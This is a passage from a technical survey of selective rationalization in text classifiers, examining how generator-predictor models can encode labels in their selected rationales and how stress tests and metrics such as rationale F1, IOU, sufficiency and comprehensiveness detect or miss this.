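Ruggeri and Signorelli train the generator and predictor separately. They freeze each candidate generator, train a new predictor for it from scratch, and use a genetic algorithm to combine and alter the best candidates. This prevents a predictor from locking a generator into an earlier choice. But a new predictor can learn a code as easily as any other pattern, so a generator that encodes the label in its rationales could still get an excellent score.

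### Why a code can beat the evidence

In the two-sentence example, a generator that always selects the better sentence has a loss of 1. A generator that can infer the label from the full text could do better by selecting sentence 1 from every negative text and sentence 2 from every positive one. The predictor could then tell the label from the sentence's position, and the loss would fall almost to zero. The curve L*(p) leaves out this solution because it assumes the same p for every text.

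Interlocking happens when training fails to find the best solution, whereas a code like this one is a best solution. A better training algorithm would help with interlocking, but it might find codes more reliably. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* points out that any earlier model of this type could in theory degenerate if its generator has enough capacity. Jethani and colleagues likewise attribute encoding to training the two components together.

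The concavity theorem also applies to codes. Suppose one generator selects the first word from negative reviews and the last word from positive ones, while another does the reverse. With a matching predictor, either can reach a loss of zero. If a generator follows each rule half the time, the position of the selected word carries no information about the label. If the words themselves are also uninformative and the labels are equally common, the lowest possible loss is about 0.69, the same as for guessing. A generator and predictor that have settled on one code must therefore pass through much higher losses to reach the opposite code, even if they move gradually.

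RNP still often selects sensible words, likely in part because the generator has to learn any code it uses. It must first infer the label from the text and then link that label to a pattern of selection, with little to guide it except the predictor's errors. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* tests what happens when the first of these tasks is already done.

### Giving the generator a label

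The paper's "introspective" generator receives the text and a label predicted by an ordinary classifier trained on full texts. The label is meant to improve the selection, since a generator without one may choose misleading words. But according to the paper, this extra input makes degeneration worse if the model has no other safeguard. Once the classifier is accurate, the generator only has to convey the predicted label through its selection, which takes just two distinguishable patterns when there are two labels.

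The test used the appearance aspect of the beer reviews, where a classifier with access to the full text was 87.6% accurate. The precision figures are from models that selected 10% of the words, and the recall figures are from models that selected 20%.

| Generator | Accuracy at 10% | Precision at 10% | Accuracy at 20% | Recall at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (RNP) | 82.1% | 86.1% | 83.9% | 80.0% |
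| With predicted label | 87.1% | 68.4% | 87.5% | 59.6% |

With the predicted label, accuracy rose almost to the level of the full text, while agreement with the human marks fell sharply. In another experiment, the introspective model's rationale for a cloudy beer that "looks pretty gross" was ". looks", "no" and "no". The words left out of its rationales were still enough to predict the label well, which suggests that they contained much of the evidence.

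The predicted label adds no information, because the classifier computes it from the same review that the generator receives. An ordinary generator could in principle compute the label too, so the extra input only makes the code easier to learn. A more capable generator should therefore be more likely to produce codes, which may be one reason why RNP fails more often when built on BERT.

The type of label probably matters as well. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* argues that codes are less likely when the model predicts a numerical rating, because the generator gets more detailed feedback. It also predicts fewer visible codes in a task with many labels, where the model classifies the relation between two things mentioned in a sentence, but it still reports quite a few failures there. For example, in a sentence about flu viruses that cause human infections, RNP selected "viruses, only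 four have caused" and left out the infections, which looks more like incomplete evidence than a code.

### How selection creates a correlation

In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu and colleagues argue that a generator's own sampling can create a correlation between the selected text and the label, even in data without spurious correlations. The generator can then use that correlation to signal the label to the predictor.

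The predictor learns from pairs of rationales and labels that a particular generator g has produced, so it estimates P(Y | Z, g). Liu and colleagues say that earlier research overlooked the difference between this and P(Y | Z).

A chance difference in how often the generator selects a token from each class can grow. Suppose every review contains a hyphen and half of all reviews are negative. By chance, an untrained generator selects the hyphen in 50% of negative reviews and 45% of positive ones, and the other selected words are uninformative. Then 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.45), or about 53%, of the reviews with a selected hyphen are negative, compared with about 48% of the rest.

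Once the predictor has learned these percentages, the generator can lower the loss by widening the gap. For a negative review, the loss is about 0.64 with the hyphen selected and 0.74 without it. For a positive review, it is about 0.75 with the hyphen and 0.65 without. Training therefore makes the generator select the hyphen more often from negative reviews and less often from positive ones, as far as it can distinguish them. If the rates reach 80% and 20%, four out of five selected hyphens come from negative reviews.

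*FR* gives the same kind of explanation for the hyphen that RNP selected from the stale beer review. The generator may have selected hyphens from negative reviews at random early in training. The predictor would then have come to rely on them, and the generator would have selected them more often.

Interlocking can then keep the code in place. By this stage, the predictor has rarely been trained on phrases like "stale cereal grains", so selecting them could raise the loss. Interlocking works the same way when the generator selects a poor sentence regardless of the label, but the selection is a code only if it depends on the label.

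Liu and colleagues express their argument as a causal graph. During training, both the trivial pattern and the label influence the generator's parameters, because each update depends on what the generator selected and on the correct answer. The generator is therefore a common effect of two otherwise unrelated things, and looking only at cases that share a common effect can make unrelated causes appear related. For example, suppose a college admits only applicants with high grades or athletic talent. Even if the two are unrelated among applicants, an admitted student without athletic talent must have high grades.

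The graph describes how training creates the link. Once the generator's parameters are fixed, the link has a more direct explanation. Whether the generator selects the hyphen depends on the rest of the review, which contains the real evidence, so the selection itself carries information about the label. Puli and colleagues define this dependence as encoding.

### Attacking the predictor

If a predictor relies on a trivial pattern, it should be easy to fool. Liu and colleagues test this with an attacker, a second generator that selects words from the same reviews but trains towards the opposite goal:

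minimise H(1 − Y, pred(attack(X))),

where attack(X) is the attacker's selection and 1 − Y is the wrong label. While the attacker learns, the predictor's parameters stay fixed.

Suppose the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of a positive review. The attacker can then flip the prediction for a negative review just by selecting a full stop from it. If the predictor instead relies on praise that occurs only in positive reviews, a negative review contains nothing the attacker can use. Liu and colleagues base this on a general property of probabilities. A suitable generator can link a pattern that occurs with both labels to either one as strongly as desired, short of certainty, but no generator can link a pattern to a label it never occurs with.

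Liu and colleagues trained an attacker alongside an otherwise normal RNP on the three beer aspects, with about 10%, 20% and 30% of the words selected. They penalized the attacker for long selections but not for scattered ones, because trivial patterns are often scattered. The attack succeeds on a review if the predictor outputs the wrong label. They describe the attack's success rate as "remarkably high" and conclude that RNP's predictor had learned trivial patterns.

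The attack shows that the predictor is easy to mislead, but trivial patterns are only one possible reason. The stale beer review also calls the beer "crisp on the front with a smooth finish", so an attacker that selected this phrase might flip the aroma prediction to positive with real praise for the wrong aspect. The predictor may also behave unpredictably on odd fragments that its generator would never select. To confirm that the predictor had learned a code, one would also have to check which words the attacker selected and whether RNP's generator selected the same ones.

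Liu and colleagues also use the attack as a repair method, called A2I. They train the predictor to give all labels equal probability when it receives the attacker's selection, alternately updating the attacker and the other two components. The attack's success rate then falls to around 50%, about the same as guessing. The predictor was trained to produce this result, so the effect on the rationales is more informative. The table compares models that selected roughly 10% of the words.

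| Aspect | RNP accuracy | RNP F1 | RNP + A2I accuracy | RNP + A2I F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer: appearance | 79.7% | 48.8% | 82.8% | 57.8% |
| Beer: aroma | 82.9% | 63.7% | 86.3% | 66.6% |
| Beer: palate | 84.7% | 58.7% | 86.6% | 62.0% |
| Hotel: location | 97.5% | 47.1% | 97.5% | 51.7% |
| Hotel: service | 97.5% | 33.5% | 97.0% | 47.1% |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 96.0% | 31.6% | 96.5% | 36.4% |

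F1 also rose on all three beer aspects when the models selected 20% or 30% of the words. The most striking result was on hotel service, where F1 rose by almost 14 percentage points while accuracy fell slightly. RNP had evidently reached about the same accuracy with much worse rationales. All the text experiments used a single random seed, but the improvement was consistent across datasets.

One worry about the repair is that the attacker might select real evidence, such as a favourable phrase in a mostly negative review, and so teach the predictor to ignore it. Liu and colleagues calculate what would happen if the generator selected the phrase from every positive review that contains it and the attacker selected it from every negative one. Let P₁ and P₂ be the shares of positive and negative reviews with the phrase. The predictor then settles on a probability of

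(2P₁ + P₂) / (2P₁ + 2P₂)

that the phrase means a positive review. This is at least 0.75 as long as the phrase is no more common in negative reviews than in positive ones, so real evidence continues to count.

But the formula applies equally to a full stop. If every review contains one, P₁ and P₂ are both 1, and the predictor would still assign a 75% probability to a positive review when the generator selects a full stop. The repair makes the code less rewarding here but does not eliminate it. The loss for a positive review would be about 0.29 with the full stop and almost zero with a phrase that occurs only in positive reviews, so training would favor the phrase.

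The higher F1 scores also don't prove that the original problem was a code. Liu and colleagues note that the attacker may select a complaint about taste from a review that praises the beer's appearance, which teaches the predictor to treat remarks about taste as neutral. They welcome this effect because it directs the model to the right aspect. But the same effect would raise F1 even if RNP had never used a code and had only selected sentences about the wrong aspect.

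## Tests with deliberately skewed training

Whether joint training ends in a trap or a code depends partly on the model's random starting parameters, so an architecture can do well in an ordinary experiment by luck. To rule this out, researchers deliberately train one component badly in advance, or add a misleading clue to the data, and then train the model as usual to see whether it recovers.

Yu and colleagues designed two such tests, the skewed predictor and biased punctuation. Liu and colleagues added the skewed generator in the *FR* paper. The original experiments all used the beer reviews and small recurrent networks.

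### A predictor trained on the wrong sentence

The skewed-predictor test depends on the fact that beer reviewers usually describe the appearance first. The human-marked words for aroma fall in the first sentence of only 0.5% of the test reviews, and those for palate in 0.2%. A predictor that has learned only from first sentences has therefore learned from the wrong part of the text. The procedure is as follows:

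1. Choose aroma or palate. Train the predictor alone for 10, 15 or 20 epochs, giving it only the first sentence of each review and the review's aroma or palate label. The batch size is 500 and the learning rate 0.001.
2. Keep the predictor's parameters and give the generator random ones.
3. Train the two together on full reviews with the usual objective, and keep the version with the best accuracy on the development set.
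4. On the test reviews, record the accuracy, the rationale F1 and how often the generator selects the first sentence.

In this experiment, the generator selects exactly one sentence from each review. The first-sentence rate is a convenient measure because it needs no human-marked words. Yu and colleagues compared RNP with their model, A2R, which adds a second predictor with soft attention. The rows with no pre-training show the results of ordinary training.

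| Aspect | Epochs on first sentence | RNP accuracy | RNP F1 | RNP first-sentence rate | A2R accuracy | A2R F1 | A2R first-sentence rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma | 0 | 84.2% | 65.9% | – | 84.9% | 70.0% | – |
| Aroma | 10 | 82.6% | 61.5% | 14.5% | 84.5% | 69.2% | 10.4% |
| Aroma | 15 | 80.4% | 49.3% | 31.2% | 81.8% | 51.7% | 35.7% |
| Aroma | 20 | 76.8% | 11.0% | 80.5% | 80.0% | 46.3% | 41.5% |
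| Palate | 0 | 83.8% | 51.0% | – | 84.0% | 58.0% | – |
| Palate | 10 | 77.3% | 5.5% | 63.9% | 82.8% | 45.5% | 27.5% |
| Palate | 15 | 77.1% | 1.3% | 83.1% | 80.9% | 27.7% | 58.0% |
| Palate | 20 | 75.6% | 0.6% | 100.0% | 76.7% | 0.6% | 97.0% |

On aroma, RNP gets worse gradually and fails only after 20 epochs of pre-training, but on palate it already fails after ten. The first-sentence rate understates the damage on palate. RNP selected a different sentence in 36% of the palate reviews, and if those selections had been as good as in ordinary training, F1 would have been about 18%. It was 5.5%, so most of those selections were also wrong.

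RNP's accuracy also fell, by about seven points on aroma and eight on palate after 20 epochs. In Liu and colleagues' version of the data, 77% of the development reviews for palate are positive. If the test set is similar, RNP's remaining 75.6% accuracy on palate is no better than always answering "positive". A developer who compared RNP's accuracy with an ordinary classifier's would probably notice that something had gone wrong.

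A2R usually recovered much better than RNP, although after 15 epochs on aroma it selected the first sentence slightly more often. It failed completely after 20 epochs on palate. To investigate this failure, Yu and colleagues removed the term that makes A2R's two predictors agree, leaving the generator to learn only from the soft-attention predictor. This purely soft model also failed, with an F1 of 2.2% and a first-sentence rate of 97.3%, so they suspected that the cause was very small gradients rather than interlocking.

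If so, RNP's failure after 20 epochs could have the same cause, and the longest pre-training is a poor test of interlocking. The palate results after ten epochs are more informative, because A2R recovered to 45.5% while RNP stayed at 5.5%. Even so, the pre-training does not handicap the two models equally. It targets the predictor that reads the selected sentence, and RNP's generator gets feedback only from that predictor. A2R's generator learns mainly from the soft-attention predictor, which shares the pre-trained recurrent layers but has its own output layer.

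This test measures whether a model can recover from a bad start. It gives little evidence about whether the model would invent a code, because a generator that selects the first sentence from every review is not using one. Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe the test as deliberately inducing degeneration.

### A rerun with borrowed baselines

Liu and colleagues repeated the skewed-predictor test with FR, whose generator and predictor share one encoder (the network that turns words into internal representations). After 10, 15 and 20 epochs of pre-training, FR's F1 on aroma was 72.8%, 69.6% and 70.6%, compared with 73.4% in ordinary training. On palate it was 57.7%, 54.5% and 52.9%, compared with 67.0%. Liu and colleagues concluded that FR was much more robust than RNP and A2R.

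The RNP and A2R figures come from Yu and colleagues, however, and those models differ from FR in more than the encoder. They select one whole sentence, while FR selects individual tokens. A sentence selector has to drop the first sentence entirely to select anything from the palate passage, but a token selector can add a few words from that passage while keeping some of the opening. Yu and colleagues also trained RNP with policy gradient, while FR uses Gumbel-softmax.

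These differences matter even without skewed training. With ordinary training, RNP's F1 on palate is 51.0% in Yu and colleagues' experiments and 65.5% in the *FR* paper. On aroma, the scores are 65.9% and 58.1%, respectively.

The two papers also seem to calculate F1 differently. FR's F1 scores are the harmonic mean of its reported precision and recall. Yu and colleagues' F1 scores are lower than the harmonic mean of their reported precision and recall, probably because they computed F1 for each review and then averaged. After ten epochs on aroma, A2R had a precision of 78.3% and a recall of 70.6%. The harmonic mean of these is 74.3%, which is higher than FR's 72.8%, although FR scores higher in every setting in the published comparison.

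It is fairer to compare how much of its own ordinary F1 each model keeps. After 10 epochs on aroma, A2R and FR both keep about 99%. After 20 epochs on palate, FR keeps 79% and A2R about 1%. The scoring method can't explain a gap that large, though token selection or the training method might explain part of it. Measuring how much the shared encoder contributes would require testing an RNP that selects tokens after the same pre-training.

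### Punctuation that agrees with the label

The biased-punctuation test leaves the model's starting parameters alone and changes the reviews:

1. Choose a level of agreement, α, of 0.7, 0.75 or 0.8.
2. Put a comma in front of each positive review with probability α, and a full stop otherwise. For negative reviews, use a full stop with probability α and a comma otherwise.
3. Train the generator and predictor together in the normal way.
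4. Record the accuracy, the rationale F1 and the first-sentence rate.

The added mark is part of the first sentence, so a model can use it only by selecting that sentence. Yu and colleagues kept α below the accuracy a model could reach using the correct sentence, so that the punctuation would be an easy clue but not the best one.

| Aspect | α | RNP accuracy | RNP F1 | RNP first-sentence rate | A2R accuracy | A2R F1 | A2R first-sentence rate |
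|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma | 0.7 | 84.7% | 63.4% | 12.6% | 85.5% | 69.0% | 12.2% |
| Aroma | 0.75 | 84.4% | 52.3% | 25.3% | 85.3% | 60.5% | 20.9% |
| Aroma | 0.8 | 83.3% | 3.4% | 99.9% | 85.8% | 53.2% | 29.8% |
| Palate | 0.7 | 83.9% | 47.3% | 24.3% | 83.5% | 50.1% | 18.8% |
| Palate | 0.75 | 80.0% | 0.6% | 100.0% | 82.8% | 47.9% | 22.0% |
| Palate | 0.8 | 82.0% | 0.6% | 100.0% | 83.6% | 43.5% | 29.6% |

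RNP changes abruptly. On palate, raising α from 0.7 to 0.75 increases the first-sentence rate from 24.3% to 100%. A2R never collapses, but at α = 0.8 it still selects the first sentence in about 30% of reviews.

Accuracy is a much weaker warning sign here than in the skewed-predictor test. At α = 0.8, RNP's accuracy on aroma is within one percentage point of its ordinary 84.2%, but its F1 drops from 65.9% to 3.4%.

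Yu and colleagues describe these failures as interlocking because the punctuation predicts the label less well than the right sentence does. But the predictor reads the whole first sentence, including the remarks about appearance. At α = 0.75, the punctuation alone would give an accuracy of 75%, while RNP reached 80.0% on palate from first sentences. A2R, which mostly selected other sentences, reached 82.8%. RNP may have been stuck, but switching to the right sentence would therefore have reduced its training loss only slightly.

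In the comma-and-full-stop code that Chang and colleagues describe, the generator creates the link between punctuation and label. Here the researchers put the link into the data, so any classifier could learn it, including one that reads the full text. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (2023) makes the same distinction, calling links already in the text "feature correlation" and links that come from the selection "mask correlation". It counts degeneration as a mask correlation.

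RNP's worst runs in this test are not codes either, because it selected the first sentence almost every time. The intermediate runs are less clear. On aroma at α = 0.75, RNP selected the first sentence from a quarter of the reviews. If it did so mainly when the punctuation agreed with the sentiment in the rest of the review, the selection would have carried information about the label. Checking this would require knowing how often the punctuation was right in the reviews where RNP selected it, in addition to the overall selection rate.

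### Planting a code in the generator

Liu and colleagues' skewed-generator test starts the model with a code already in place:

1. Use each review's class label as the target for the first entry of the mask. The generator should select the first token if the review is positive and omit it if the review is negative.
2. Train the generator alone on this task until its accuracy passes a threshold of 60%, 65%, 70% or 75%. Accuracy rises quickly in the first few epochs and tends to overshoot, so record the actual value.
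3. Keep the generator's parameters and give the predictor random ones.
4. Train both together on the full reviews, with the usual objective.
5. Record the accuracy, the share of tokens selected and the rationale F1.

The predictor can now learn the label from whether the first token is present, whatever the token is. The experiment used the palate aspect, which is relatively hard to learn and on which RNP and FR have similar F1 scores in ordinary training.

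| Threshold | RNP: accuracy of planted code | RNP: final accuracy | RNP: F1 | FR: accuracy of planted code | FR: final accuracy | FR: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63.1% | 87.2% | 43.9% | 62.2% | 84.0% | 59.6% |
| 65% | 66.6% | 83.9% | 42.7% | 66.3% | 81.5% | 63.4% |
| 70% | 71.3% | 84.1% | 10.8% | 70.8% | 88.3% | 58.1% |
| 75% | 75.5% | 87.6% | 8.8% | 75.6% | 84.8% | 51.0% |

With the strongest code, RNP kept an accuracy of 87.6%, but its F1 fell to 8.8%. FR had slightly lower accuracy and an F1 of 51.0%. This F1 was 16 points lower than with ordinary training, but FR still selected a good deal of the right text.

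This test resembles degeneration much more closely than the other two do. A planted code that is right 75% of the time is initially as useful to the predictor as punctuation with α = 0.75. Either can lower the loss from 0.69, the value for guessing, to about 0.56. But the punctuation stays at 75% throughout training, whereas the generator can use the rest of the review to improve its code until it predicts the label very well.

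RNP's F1 of 8.8% is below chance. The model selected 14.7% of the tokens and people had marked 12.4%, so a random selection would score about 13%. Something must have drawn the generator away from the palate passage, possibly the penalty on switches between selected and unselected tokens. Once the generator selects the first token, it incurs the smallest penalty by filling its quota with the words that follow, which are usually about appearance.

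F1 can't show whether the models kept using the first token to signal the label. The annotated palate reviews average 128 tokens, so RNP selected about 19 from each, and the first token can change the score only slightly. RNP might have dropped the code but kept selecting the opening of the review. FR might have selected the right passage and still used the first token as a signal, much like the selector Zheng and colleagues describe, which displays all the evidence along with a cue. Counting how often each model selected the first token from positive and from negative reviews would show whether it still used the code.

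The accuracy figures are also weaker evidence than they look. All the hotel accuracies in the *FR* paper are multiples of 0.5%, which is consistent with test sets of 200 annotated reviews. If the beer accuracies also come from annotated reviews, the 87.6% for palate was measured on 805 reviews, 785 of them positive. A classifier that always answered "positive" would then score 97.5%, so the 87.6% wouldn't show that the predictor distinguished the two labels. The F1 scores are also based almost entirely on positive reviews, from which the generator had learned to select the first token.

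FR may also have had an advantage at the start. The protocol calls for a pre-trained generator and a randomly initialised predictor, but FR's generator and predictor share an encoder and can differ only in their final layers. FR's predictor therefore started with an encoder that had already learned something about recognising palate sentiment from full reviews. RNP's predictor started with random weights, so the planted code would have been its quickest way to reduce the loss.

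### The same test on hate speech

Ruggeri and Signorelli reran the skewed-generator test on different data and with several random seeds. Their main dataset was HateXplain, which contains about 20,000 social media posts, each annotated by at least three people. They dropped posts longer than 30 tokens, treated hateful and offensive posts as one class, and counted a word as part of the human rationale if most annotators had marked it.

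Their other dataset consisted of 10,000 random strings of 20 characters. Each string contained one of three patterns, "aba", "baa" or "abc", which determined its class. They also added fragments of the other patterns, so that a model would need the complete pattern to identify the class.

They pre-trained the generator for ten epochs instead of stopping at a set accuracy. Besides FR, they tested MGR, which uses several generators with one predictor; MCD, the method from *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*; G-RAT, which adds a soft-attention model as a guide; and their own genetic method, GenSPP. The table shows averages over seeds, with the spread after the ± sign. Classification F1 measures how well the models predict the labels.

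| Model | HateXplain classification F1, ordinary / skewed | HateXplain rationale F1, ordinary | HateXplain rationale F1, skewed | Strings rationale F1, ordinary | Strings rationale F1, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FR | 72.1 / 71.0 | 31.2 ± 2.6 | 7.2 ± 2.3 | 54.1 ± 4.0 | 58.9 ± 3.2 |
| MGR | 71.1 / 71.1 | 29.4 ± 4.8 | 14.5 ± 4.8 | 50.3 ± 11.2 | 37.5 ± 12.3 |
| MCD | 70.4 / 70.9 | 27.9 ± 1.7 | 13.9 ± 10.1 | 65.7 ± 3.8 | 62.9 ± 2.4 |
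| G-RAT | 73.9 / 73.2 | 36.2 ± 1.6 | 34.3 ± 1.2 | 50.2 ± 7.8 | 47.5 ± 12.8 |
| GenSPP | 69.7 / 69.9 | 42.6 ± 0.7 | 42.8 ± 0.7 | 76.0 ± 0.6 | 74.3 ± 0.6 |

FR, which had looked robust on the beer reviews, did worst on HateXplain. Its rationale F1 fell from 31.2% to 7.2%, while its classification F1 fell by about one point. The low spread suggests that this happened with every seed.

The planted code may have been stronger than in the *FR* paper, because ten epochs is a long time for a task whose accuracy rises quickly in the first few. The posts are also much shorter than beer reviews, and FR selected about 3.5 tokens from each, so the first token could take up more than a quarter of the rationale. But one wrong token in 3.5 would not alone reduce F1 by three quarters, so most of the other selected words must also have been wrong.

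The random strings are a weaker test of codes, which may be why FR's F1 did not fall there. They have three classes, but selecting or omitting the first character can separate only two groups. A predictor that relied on this signal alone would confuse at least two of the classes, so the generator still had to provide other information.

GenSPP's apparently complete recovery was on an easier task than the other methods faced. GenSPP searches through a population of candidate generators, and Ruggeri and Signorelli planted the code in only one generator, which the search could discard. They also tried a harder version in which the whole initial population consisted of noisy copies of the skewed generator. After 100 generations, classification F1 on HateXplain was 66.4%, about three points below its ordinary level.

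Another problem with GenSPP's score, the best in a test meant to expose planted codes, is that the model found a code of its own. On HateXplain, it learned to select nothing from posts without hate speech. Ruggeri and Signorelli regard this as useful flexibility, but it is also a code under Puli and colleagues' definition. An empty rationale contains no words, so any information the predictor gets from it comes from the fact that the generator left it empty. People might well accept this code, since a harmless post has no hateful words to highlight. But the generator determines the label of these posts before the predictor receives any input, and the user can't check why.

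Ruggeri and Signorelli interpret the variation between seeds as a sign that the other models often fail to escape interlocking. But the skewed generator starts with a code, so a low score could mean that a model kept the code, got stuck on a poor selection, or both. Their results do show that the outcome can depend heavily on the seed. MCD's average of 13.9% had a spread of 10.1 points, so a researcher who ran it once might have reported either a near-recovery or a total failure.

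### Single runs and artificial starts

The beer results include no comparable information about how much scores vary by chance. Yu and colleagues report a spread for A2R in ordinary training, but not for any of the skewed runs. The *FR* paper gives one figure per setting, and some of them change in unexpected directions. On palate, FR's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 83.1% as the misleading pre-training increased from 10 to 20 epochs. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu and colleagues say that they took their single fixed seed from the FR code, which suggests that the earlier results also came from single runs. Chance is unlikely to explain a total collapse on several settings, but it could explain the sudden drop in RNP's F1 between planted codes of 67% and 71%.

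Ruggeri and Signorelli rejected the beer and hotel reviews because they found that data had leaked between the training, development and test sets, that the test sets were too small (200 to 800 reviews), and that only one person had annotated each review, even though choosing which words to mark is subjective. Until their rerun, the evidence from tests with skewed training came from two aspects of a single collection of beer reviews.

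It is also uncertain how often ordinary training produces anything like these starts. No one would normally train a predictor on first sentences for 20 epochs, or teach a generator to signal the label with the first token. Yu and colleagues argue that the skewed runs exaggerate a real problem, because RNP tends to select remarks about the wrong aspect early in ordinary training. The closest natural parallel to planted codes is the introspective generator in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, which receives a predicted label and also combines high accuracy with poor rationales. Both parallels make the tests relevant, but neither shows how often such failures occur.

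The tests therefore compare architectures and can't show whether a particular classifier, trained from an ordinary start, has degenerated. Even if an architecture fails after skewed training, the deployed classifier may not have degenerated, and an architecture that recovers may still learn a code that the skewed training didn't introduce.

Larger models may produce degenerate rationales even without skewed training. In *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, RNP built on BERT consistently selected meaningless tokens with ordinary training. Its accuracy on aroma was still higher (82%) than that of the version built on a small recurrent network (78%).

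## Human agreement, sufficiency and comprehensiveness as measures

To check a trained classifier, researchers usually score its rationales on test data. Some scores compare the selected words with words that people marked. Others measure how well a model can predict the label from the rationale alone or from the rest of the text alone. A useful test case for these scores is Chang and colleagues' code, in which the rationale is a single comma for a negative review and a single full stop for a positive one.

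### Overlap with human-marked words

In one positive review, people marked a 27-token sentence about the beer's appearance, and the generator selects only that sentence's final full stop. Precision is 100% and recall is 4%, so rationale F1 is 7%. A full stop from any other sentence would give an F1 of zero, so the code scores very low either way.

In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) introduced a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked rationales, along with a stricter overlap score. Intersection over union (IOU) is the number of tokens two spans share, divided by the number that at least one of them covers. A selected span matches a marked one if their IOU is above 0.5, and IOU F1 is the F1 score for these matches. If people marked "stale cereal grains dominate" and the model selected "grains dominate", the IOU is exactly 0.5, so the spans do not match.

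The two overlap scores can diverge. DeYoung and colleagues trained RNP on film reviews without showing it any human rationales, and it reached a token F1 of 0.32 but an IOU F1 of only 0.01. Training with human rationales raised IOU F1 to 0.12 but lowered token F1 to 0.29. Without them, RNP had probably been selecting scattered words, some of them in the right passages.

Low overlap also has several possible causes. On CoS-E, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, RNP was about as accurate when trained without human rationales (47.6%) as with them (47.7%), but its token F1 was zero rather than 0.33. DeYoung and colleagues attribute the zero to unstable REINFORCE training, a cause that could not be identified from the score alone.

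A rationale can overlap closely with the human annotation and still contain a code if the generator selects all the evidence and adds a cue. For example, if the generator selects the whole marked sentence and one punctuation mark from elsewhere in the review, precision is 96%, recall is 100% and F1 is 98%.

Human annotators also disagree with one another, which limits the score a good model can get. In ERASER, individual annotators had an average F1 of 0.80 against the majority's choice on film reviews, and 0.62 on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an average IOU of 0.35 between annotators on HateXplain, so a typical pair of annotators would fail ERASER's test for a match. For a single pair, an IOU of 0.35 corresponds to an F1 of 52%. This makes GenSPP's rationale F1 of 43% on the same dataset look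 better, although Ruggeri and Signorelli used only the shorter posts and compared the model with the majority's choice.

### Keeping or deleting the rationale

ERASER's other main scores need no human-marked words. Let ŷ be the label that a model predicts from the full text X. The scores compare the probability of ŷ given the full text with its probability given only part of the text:

sufficiency = p(ŷ | X) − p(ŷ | Z)

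comprehensiveness = p(ŷ | X) − p(ŷ | complement)

In ERASER, a low sufficiency score is good because it means the rationale alone preserves the prediction, and a high comprehensiveness score is good because it means deleting the rationale weakens the prediction. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* uses the same names for conditions on how much information the text contains about the label, whereas ERASER's scores depend on how confident one trained model is.

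DeYoung and colleagues computed these scores only for methods that rank the words of a text after an ordinary classifier has read all of it, and averaged them over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. They did not compute them for RNP or any other select-then-predict model, because they considered such models "inherently faithful", since the predictor sees only the selected words.

Applying the scores to a select-then-predict model requires choosing which model supplies the probabilities. The table gives invented values for a negative review from which the generator selected one comma.

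| Source of the probabilities | Full review | Comma only | Review without the comma | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own predictor | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.58 | −0.39 | 0.02 |
| A classifier trained on full reviews | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.00 |

The predictor has learned that a lone comma means "negative". The full review contains many commas and full stops, so the predictor assigns that label with less confidence. The code therefore gets a sufficiency score that is better than perfect. With the separate classifier, the code gets a bad sufficiency score, because a comma gives that classifier no information about the label. Comprehensiveness is poor with both models, because deleting one comma leaves all the evidence in place.

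A separate classifier can still miss a code that uses relevant-looking words. In the invented film review discussed earlier, "terrible" describes the writer's day and "not great" describes the film. The classifier would probably label "terrible" negative by itself, so the rationale would score well on sufficiency. It would again score poorly on comprehensiveness, because "not great" would remain after "terrible" is removed.

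*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measures sufficiency and comprehensiveness by how often the predicted label changes, rather than by the change in probability. With the model's own predictor, the comma still passes the sufficiency test and fails the comprehensiveness test.

### Empty and random rationales

Good rationales can score badly on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) found that human-marked words do not necessarily do well on either measure, and that the results depend heavily on the model. One reason is that a model has a default prediction when it receives no text.

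Suppose a classifier gives a harmless comment a 90% probability of being harmless, and gives a blank input 85%. An empty rationale then has a sufficiency score of 0.05, which is nearly perfect. The paper corrects for this by measuring sufficiency relative to a blank input. It first reverses the score so that higher is better,

S(Z) = 1 − max(0, p(ŷ | X) − p(ŷ | Z)),

and then rescales it:

normalised sufficiency = (S(Z) − S(blank)) / (1 − S(blank)).

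The empty rationale now scores zero. This correction matters for models like GenSPP, which learned to select nothing from posts without hate speech. But it does not penalise the comma. If the predictor in the table gives a blank input a probability of 0.5, then S(blank) is 0.9 and S(comma) is 1, so the comma gets the highest possible normalised score.

Random words provide another useful comparison. On ERASER's film reviews, randomly ranked words scored 0.33 on sufficiency, compared with 0.10 for words ranked by attention weights. On its clinical trial reports, random words scored −0.03 and attention weights −0.02, so both appeared better than a perfect score of 0. The classifier for those reports was weak, with an F1 of 0.43, and its confidence hardly depended on which words it received. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) found that the scores can also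 mislead when the test texts come from a different domain than the training texts, and it also recommends comparing them with scores for random rankings.

### Unnatural inputs

Deleting most of a review produces text unlike anything an ordinary classifier saw in training, so a common objection is that a fall in confidence might come from the strangeness of the input instead of the loss of evidence. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this objection needs a better argument. They point out that for a single trained model, the cause of the fall is clear, because only the input changed.

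Hase and colleagues argue that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data. But on inputs unlike the training data, the model's output depends largely on its random starting weights and training settings. As an example, they imagine a BERT model that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To test how important a word is, a researcher replaces it with BERT's special mask token and sees how the prediction changes. The mask token never appeared in the sentiment training, so the model had no data from which to learn a prediction for it, yet every importance score would depend on that prediction.

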